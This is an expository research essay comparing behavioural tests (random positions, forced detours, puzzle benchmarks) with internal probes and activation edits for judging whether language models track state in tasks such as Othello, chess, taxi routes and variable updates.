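A program changes the values of its variables much as an instruction changes the contents of a box. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* includes StateBench, a test with four kinds of change:

- A variable receives a value that never changes, as in `x = 4`.
- A later line overwrites the value, as in `x = 4` followed by `x = 2`.
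- The new value depends on the old one, as in `x = x + 5`.
- Two variables swap values.

When lines only overwrite values, a model can search backwards for the last line that sets the variable and ignore everything before it. With additions or swaps, almost any earlier line may affect the answer. The four versions of each item have the same number of variables and the same placement of changes, so neither factor can explain why one version is harder than another.

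Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well on the first two kinds. On the other two, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. So even strong models of late 2026 lose track of state in long sequences when they can't rely on the last mention of a variable.

Real programs contain both easy and hard cases. In a collection of short Python functions, some results depended on very few steps and others on nearly every step.

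StateBench also presents the same sequences in six formats. Small models scored almost perfectly on the easiest items when the format resembled a well-known test of long-text reading, but close to chance when the same items described changes to spreadsheet cells. The rules and correct answers were identical, so the comparison tests the effect of familiar wording. It does not test unfamiliar states, and the results are more like a chatbot's trouble with an odd FEN line than a chess master's trouble with a random board.

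### Tower of Hanoi and river crossings

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for `n` disks has `2^n − 1` moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to write out every move for this and three other puzzles, and checked each move with a simulator. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to zero on all four.

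Small errors add up here, as they do over a long chess game. A model that makes one invalid move in 1,000 and never recovers would solve about 77% of puzzles with 8 disks (255 moves), 36% with 10 disks (1,023 moves) and 2% with 12 disks (4,095 moves). Success on whole puzzles can therefore collapse even if the model follows each move as well as before. Shojaee and colleagues instead interpret the collapse as a fundamental limit on reasoning.

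Output limits explain some of the failures. The main models could write at most 64,000 tokens, and 15 disks require 32,767 moves, which leaves fewer than two tokens per move. At ten tokens per move, a full solution would fit for 12 disks but not for 13. The limit can't explain failures on smaller puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues also report that models wrote less as puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though the models were well below the limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes this as a sign that the models recognised they could not finish.

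*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests asking models for a short program that prints the moves for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In a preliminary test with 15 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that the models can write the method as code, but it does not test state tracking, because the computer running the program keeps track of the disks.

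The river puzzles have a different flaw, which is that some of them can't be solved. Several pairs, each an actor and an agent, must cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. For four or more pairs, Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three people. Six or more pairs can't cross in that boat under these rules, so a model's failure on a puzzle of that size isn't evidence about its abilities.

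Shojaee and colleagues always began the Tower of Hanoi with all the disks on one peg, the usual starting position in textbooks. A counterpart of random chess positions would be easy to make, because any distribution of the disks over the three pegs gives exactly one legal position. Ten disks therefore have `3^10`, or 59,049, positions, and the standard solution passes through only 1,024 of them. A tester could start from one of the others and ask for the position after a given list of moves, which would test tracking without requiring the model to find a solution.

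### Taxi routes with forced detours

The closest counterpart to random legal play comes from Vafa and colleagues, who trained transformers on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan. Each sequence gives a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. The state is the current intersection and the destination, and the street map determines which turns are legal.

One model learned from shortest routes, another from nearly shortest routes that the researchers produced by slightly changing the street lengths, and a third from random walks through the city. All three chose a legal next turn almost every time, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes for new trips were valid.

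The models did much worse on sequence compression and sequence distinction. Compression here compares routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, and distinction compares routes that lead to different states. For distinction, *precision* is the share of the differences the model finds that are real, and *recall* is the share of the real differences that it finds.

Vafa and colleagues then forced the models to take detours. At each step, a random legal turn had a fixed probability of replacing the model's choice, and the model had to find its way from there. The last five columns give the share of valid routes for different detour probabilities.

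| Training routes | Compression | Distinction, precision / recall | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A single detour seems to have been enough to make most routes fail for the model trained on shortest paths. Its training sequences average about 41 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about a third of routes of similar length would contain one. In a harsher version, where the detour was always the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, 34% of its routes failed.

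The model trained on random walks had many more parameters than this one and about 40 times as much training text. Size alone can't explain its success, because the model trained on nearly shortest routes was just as large and still failed. Training on odd routes is a more likely explanation, although the random-walk model also had nearly three times as much training text as the model trained on nearly shortest routes. Detours also make trips longer, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake.

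Even the random-walk model did not learn a coherent map. The map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from its routes included streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. Yet the model did well on detours, so a model can evidently fail a strict test of its world model and still handle most unfamiliar routes.

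General language models can also solve a task without treating equivalent states alike. In a puzzle about seating three people in three seats, GPT-4 always gave the right seating when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted different further clues after each, and its compression score was only 0.21. The test doesn't compare familiar and unfamiliar puzzles, so it can't show whether the inconsistency comes from relying on common patterns.

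Vafa and colleagues repeated the detour test with two models of the board game Othello. The model trained on championship games failed immediately, while the one trained on artificial games continued to play almost perfectly. The pattern is less clear in chess, where Balogh and Jelasity's models still made many errors after training on random games.

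## Probing compared with behavioural tests

An illegal move in a random game usually doesn't show whether the model lost track of the board or misapplied a rule. Researchers use probing to try to tell which happened, by testing whether the board position can be decoded from the model's internal activations.

### Training and scoring a board probe

While a model reads a game, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To train a probe, a researcher runs an already trained model on some games, records the activations after each move and pairs them with the true board. This doesn't change the model. The probe learns to predict what is on a square from the activations alone. The 13 possible answers are empty and each of the six kinds of piece in either colour.

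Karvonen trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares. For one square, the calculation is

`P = softmax(A · W)`

Here `A` is the list of 512 activations, `W` is a 512 × 13 table of weights, and softmax converts the 13 resulting scores into probabilities. A linear probe like this can only add up weighted activations, so it has little capacity to work out a chess position by itself.

For the larger Chess-GPT model, the best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in 10,000 new games. The same kind of probe reached 74.7% on an untrained network, presumably because so many squares are easy to predict. For example, with 24 pieces on the board, a probe that always predicts "empty" is correct on 62.5% of squares.

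A per-square accuracy of 99.6% means about one wrong square in every four boards. If each error falls on a different board, only 74% of boards are exactly right, but if the errors cluster on a few boards, the share could be above 99%. In the comments on *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, where the accuracy was 99.2%, a reader pointed out that as few as half of the boards might be exactly right.

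Balogh and Jelasity also report accuracy on only the squares that hold a piece or where the probe predicts one. For their next-move model trained on 16 million human games, accuracy is 91.8% on these squares, compared with 97.0% on all squares. Their probes get worse at locating pieces as a game goes on, but overall accuracy stays high because more squares are empty.

### Control tasks and edits

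A high-scoring probe may have learned to calculate the board from traces of the moves in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. As a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

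| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear probe learned the random labels almost as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that the source of a probe's accuracy is unclear when selectivity (the gap between its accuracy on real and random labels) is low.

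*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but criticises this control task. In real sentences, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label. The task may therefore be a trivial memory exercise that doesn't resemble language.

A better control for chess would match positions by move number, for example by pairing the activations after move 20 of one game with the board after move 20 of another. Any accuracy that remained would come from what boards usually look like at that stage. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes on a model's written reasoning, shuffling the correct labels among states from the same point in the reasoning.

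Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the board. To test this, researchers edit the activations so that the probe reads a different board, then check whether the model's moves fit the edited board. The edit has to change which moves are legal, or the moves can't show whether it worked. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) requires this of every edited board in its experiments on the board game Othello.

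### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but the colours depend on the whole sequence of moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. In new games, its top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then trained another version after excluding all games that began with a particular one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so the model wasn't just replaying memorised games.

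Nonlinear probes misread 1.7% of the squares at the best layer, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. To test whether the model used the board state that the probes decoded, the researchers edited the activations to flip one disc in each of 1,000 positions. They compared the model's most likely moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both wrong and missing moves as errors. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could reach the edited board, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

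These unreachable boards are analogous to randomly placed chess pieces, except that the strange position goes directly into the activations instead of the prompt. The model can evidently apply the rules to an impossible board. But each edit changed only one disc, so most of the board still looked normal.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself rather than read it from the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Earlier linear probes, which classified discs as black or white, got at most 75.0% of squares right. A linear probe reached 99.6% when it instead classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move. Storing the board this way lets the model use the same rule for both players.

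Linear probes also make editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 for flipped discs and from 2.73 to 0.02 for erased ones.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and reports up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board with an unsupervised method. This is further evidence that information about the board is in the models themselves, but it doesn't test whether they use it.

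### Random games and championship games

A version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games learned the rules much less well than the version trained on random games. Its top predicted move was illegal 5.17% of the time, about 500 times as often, and the best nonlinear probe misclassified 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the random-game version.

This could be because strong players avoid most legal moves, so their games reveal less about the rules. But the random training set was also nearly 180 times as large, with 20 million games compared with about 112,000. Vafa and colleagues found that the model trained on random games also treats equivalent openings more consistently, but they tested the same two models, so the difference in training set size could explain their result too.

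In chess, the amount of training data seems to matter more than its type. Chess-GPT learned an accurate representation of the board from human games, but it trained on 16 million of them. Balogh and Jelasity trained two chess models on 500,000 games each, one on random games and the other on high-quality human games. When tested on new games of the kind it was trained on, the random-game model made legal moves 96.3% of the time and the human-game model 96.4%. These figures don't show how well either model would do on the other kind of game.

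### Editing Chess-GPT's board

Karvonen edited Chess-GPT's internal representation of the board in 5,000 positions. In each one, he subtracted the probe's weights for a piece the model was about to move, on that piece's square, from the model's activations. This should make the model represent the square as empty. He left the list of moves in the prompt unchanged.

Without the edit, 40.5% of the larger model's moves were legal on the board with the piece missing, because the model usually still tried to move it. With the edit, 92.0% were legal. Only 85.4% of the edited model's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only with the piece gone. In those moves, the model must have moved other pieces onto or through the vacated square. This is good evidence that the model uses the board, and that the edit did more than discourage it from moving the missing piece.

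The edits could have side effects. After one edit removed a white pawn as intended, the probe read the other pawns less clearly. When Karvonen chose the best edit strength separately for each position, about 98% of moves were legal, so some of the remaining errors came from the editing method.

### A board made of local rules

A model may represent the board accurately and use that representation, but still compute it from many small patterns. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, argues that Othello-GPT works this way. One of the model's rules is roughly that if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule gives the wrong answer when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct the error.

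The model also seems to find legal moves with local rules. In Othello, 1,036 patterns of discs on particular squares make a move legal. Individual neurons in three of the model's eight layers detected 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons in the middle layers made the corresponding move only about 1.5% less likely on average, so the model doesn't depend heavily on any one of them.

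These neurons resemble a chess player's chunks, since each responds to a small group of pieces on fixed squares. But the model learned these patterns from random games. Enough of them together can amount to the full rule, so a model can rely on patterns and still track the state. Its reliance on them would show in rare positions that the patterns don't cover, and the interim report suggests that such positions may cause the model's few illegal moves.

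The report doesn't rule out that the model also uses a single compact algorithm. One commenter argues that any algorithm would look like many unrelated local checks if a network ran all its steps in parallel. Another points out that updating the board one move at a time could take 60 steps, while the model has only eight layers. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) treats the rules and the board as parts of the same process, in which the model updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

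### A readable board that may not guide the moves

Balogh and Jelasity's results are a more serious challenge to probing, because they suggest that the board their probes decode is largely unrelated to the moves the models predict. They calculated two gradients, one for errors in the probed board and one for errors in the predicted move. Each gradient is the direction in which changing the activations would change the error fastest. If the board and the move depended on the same features, the two directions should overlap. In all 24 models, they were almost at right angles, with an average cosine distance between 0.966 and 1.000, where 1 is exactly a right angle.

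They also used an opponent that chose its moves to make the probe as wrong as possible. Models trained on random games failed less often against this opponent than against one that moved at random. When the models did make illegal moves, these were usually illegal on the probed board as well: 81% to 98% of them in models trained on the three largest datasets, and 43% to 74% in those trained on 500,000 games. If a wrong board had caused the illegal moves, they should have been legal on that board. (The paper's text and table caption define this measure in opposite ways. These figures follow the caption, which is the only reading that fits the paper's conclusion.)

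Finally, they trained some models to predict moves and report the board at the same time. For the largest set of human games, this raised the probe's accuracy on pieces from 91.8% to 99.99%, but the share of legal moves stayed at about 99.8%.

However, all these probes read only the last layer, where the model only has to convert its activations into probabilities for the next token. If the model used its representation of the board in a middle layer to work out the legal moves, changing what remains of that representation in the last layer would not affect its predictions.

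Karvonen's edits of the smaller, eight-layer Chess-GPT model fit this explanation. The table shows the percentage of moves that were legal on the edited board when he edited only one layer. Without an edit to the model, 41.0% were legal on that board.

| Layer edited | Legal moves |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

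An edit at layer 5 usually changed the moves as intended, while an edit at the last layer had almost no effect. Someone who probed only the last layer could wrongly conclude that the model didn't use its representation of the board.

The joint training has a similar weakness, because it rewards a model for having the board in its last layer, and the model may complete the board too late to use it. Still, Chess-GPT's results don't prove that Balogh and Jelasity's models use a board in their middle layers. Those models are larger and are trained on a different notation, and nobody seems to have repeated the edits on them.

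### The two methods side by side

| | Board probe | Random-position test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access needed | the model's activations | only its answers |
| False positives | the probe computes the board, or reads one that the model doesn't use | a shortcut produces legal moves |
| False negatives | wrong layer, or a board in a form the probe can't read | trouble with the notation or rules, or imitation of weak players |
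| Evidence of use | only with edits | the answer depends on something the model uses, but not necessarily a board |
| Locating an error | can identify the square and the layer | needs further questions |

The black-or-white probes on Othello-GPT gave a clear false negative. The model did represent the board, but in a different form from the one the probes tested for.

A model can make illegal moves even when a probe can read the board from it. In Balogh and Jelasity's jointly trained model for human games, the probe read almost every piece correctly in ordinary games, yet an opponent looking for illegal replies still made the model fail in about 35% of games. The probe may have been less accurate in those games, but misread boards can't easily explain the illegal moves in games against the opponent that tried to mislead the probe, because 98% of those moves were also illegal on the probed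 board. Similarly, a probe found the correct intersection 91% of the time in a taxi-route model whose routes mostly failed after a few detours.

Othello-GPT is the opposite case, because it can identify legal moves even when probes cannot reliably recover the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. As the game went on, there was a growing share of positions where the probes did not find the correct board in any layer. Late in the game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the model may need only a simple rule to identify them. The pattern was similar when the researchers required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that make the moves legal.

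The model was still using the board in the second half of the game, when edits to it reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model probably combines the board with shortcuts. If so, neither legal moves nor a readable board would be enough to show how it reached a particular answer.

Probes can also explain a failure that a behavioural test only detects. Chess-GPT plays badly after random openings, and Karvonen suspected that it was imitating weak players. A probe for playing strength classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as played by weak players. This supports his explanation, but he had trained the probe on ordinary games, so it might be unreliable on those with random openings.

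### Are random-position tests cleaner?

Anyone can run random-position tests on a commercial model without access to its activations, which probes require. Harang and colleagues developed their behavioural test partly for this reason. Random-position tests may also seem cleaner than probes because they compare a model's answers directly with the rules.

Behavioural tests also avoid the risk that a probe learns the task itself. But the tester still has to choose a prompt, a notation and a way to score the answers, and each choice can hide an ability or make a task easier. Thresholds for accepted moves are a particular problem. Balogh and Jelasity counted a move as accepted if the model gave it a probability of at least 1%, and found that the accepted moves often disagreed with the probed board. Models trained on human games give many legal but bad moves a probability below 1%, so we should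 expect some disagreement even if the probed board is completely accurate.

Real and random positions usually differ in more than familiarity, which makes it hard to attribute a difference in performance to familiarity alone. Randomly placed pieces produce far more checks, random games last longer, and random openings can make a model imitate weak players. A tester can match positions for checks and game length, but preventing imitation is harder if the only output is a move.

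Success on a behavioural test is also open to interpretation. A correct move on a random board comes from something the model uses, whereas a probe can read information that has no effect on the model's output. But the model may be using a shortcut, as Othello-GPT seems to do late in the game. It is much harder to write out the full position correctly using a shortcut.

Failure on a random-position test is the weakest evidence about whether a model tracks the board, because a model can make illegal moves for many reasons besides representing the board incorrectly. So although these tests are easier to run than probes, they do not generally give clearer evidence.

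### Probing a model during random games

Running probes while a model plays through random games could combine the two methods. None of the chess studies described here seems to report how accurately a board probe trained on human games decodes positions from random ones. Walker and Lyons's human and random test games would suit this experiment because they have equal lengths and exact labels for the state after every half-move. The labels also include facts that an ordinary board probe leaves out, such as castling rights.

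A researcher would train probes at every layer of a model trained on human games, using human games for some probes and random games for others. Both kinds of probe are necessary because one trained only on human games may itself rely on familiar patterns, such as kings usually standing on the right-hand side of the board. If that probe fails on random games but one trained on random games succeeds, the information is still in the model. The researcher would score moved pieces separately and compare the results with a control that shuffles boards from the same half-move.

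The model would also choose a move in each position. The table gives the likeliest explanation for each combination.

| Probed board | Model's move | Likeliest explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Legal | The model tracks the state |
| Right | Illegal | It misapplies a rule or doesn't use the board |
| Wrong | Legal | The error doesn't affect the move, the model uses a shortcut, or the probe is wrong |
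| Wrong | Illegal, but legal on the probed board | The model has lost track of the state |
| Wrong | Illegal on both boards | Unclear |

If a model makes more illegal moves in random games but the boards decoded by the probe stay equally accurate, it probably has trouble with the rules or with using the board. If the decoded boards also become less accurate, and the illegal moves tend to be legal on those boards, the model is probably failing to track the pieces.

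Editing could then test whether the wrong board causes the illegal moves. Suppose 50 illegal moves are legal on the probed board. The researcher corrects the wrong squares in the middle layers and lets the model choose again. Because any disturbance might change the model's choice, the researcher also makes equally strong edits to squares irrelevant to the move, as a control. If the corrections make 40 of the moves legal and the control edits make only 5 legal, the wrong board probably caused about 35 of the 50 errors. The researcher should choose the layers and the strength of the edits using separate games, as with the prompt.
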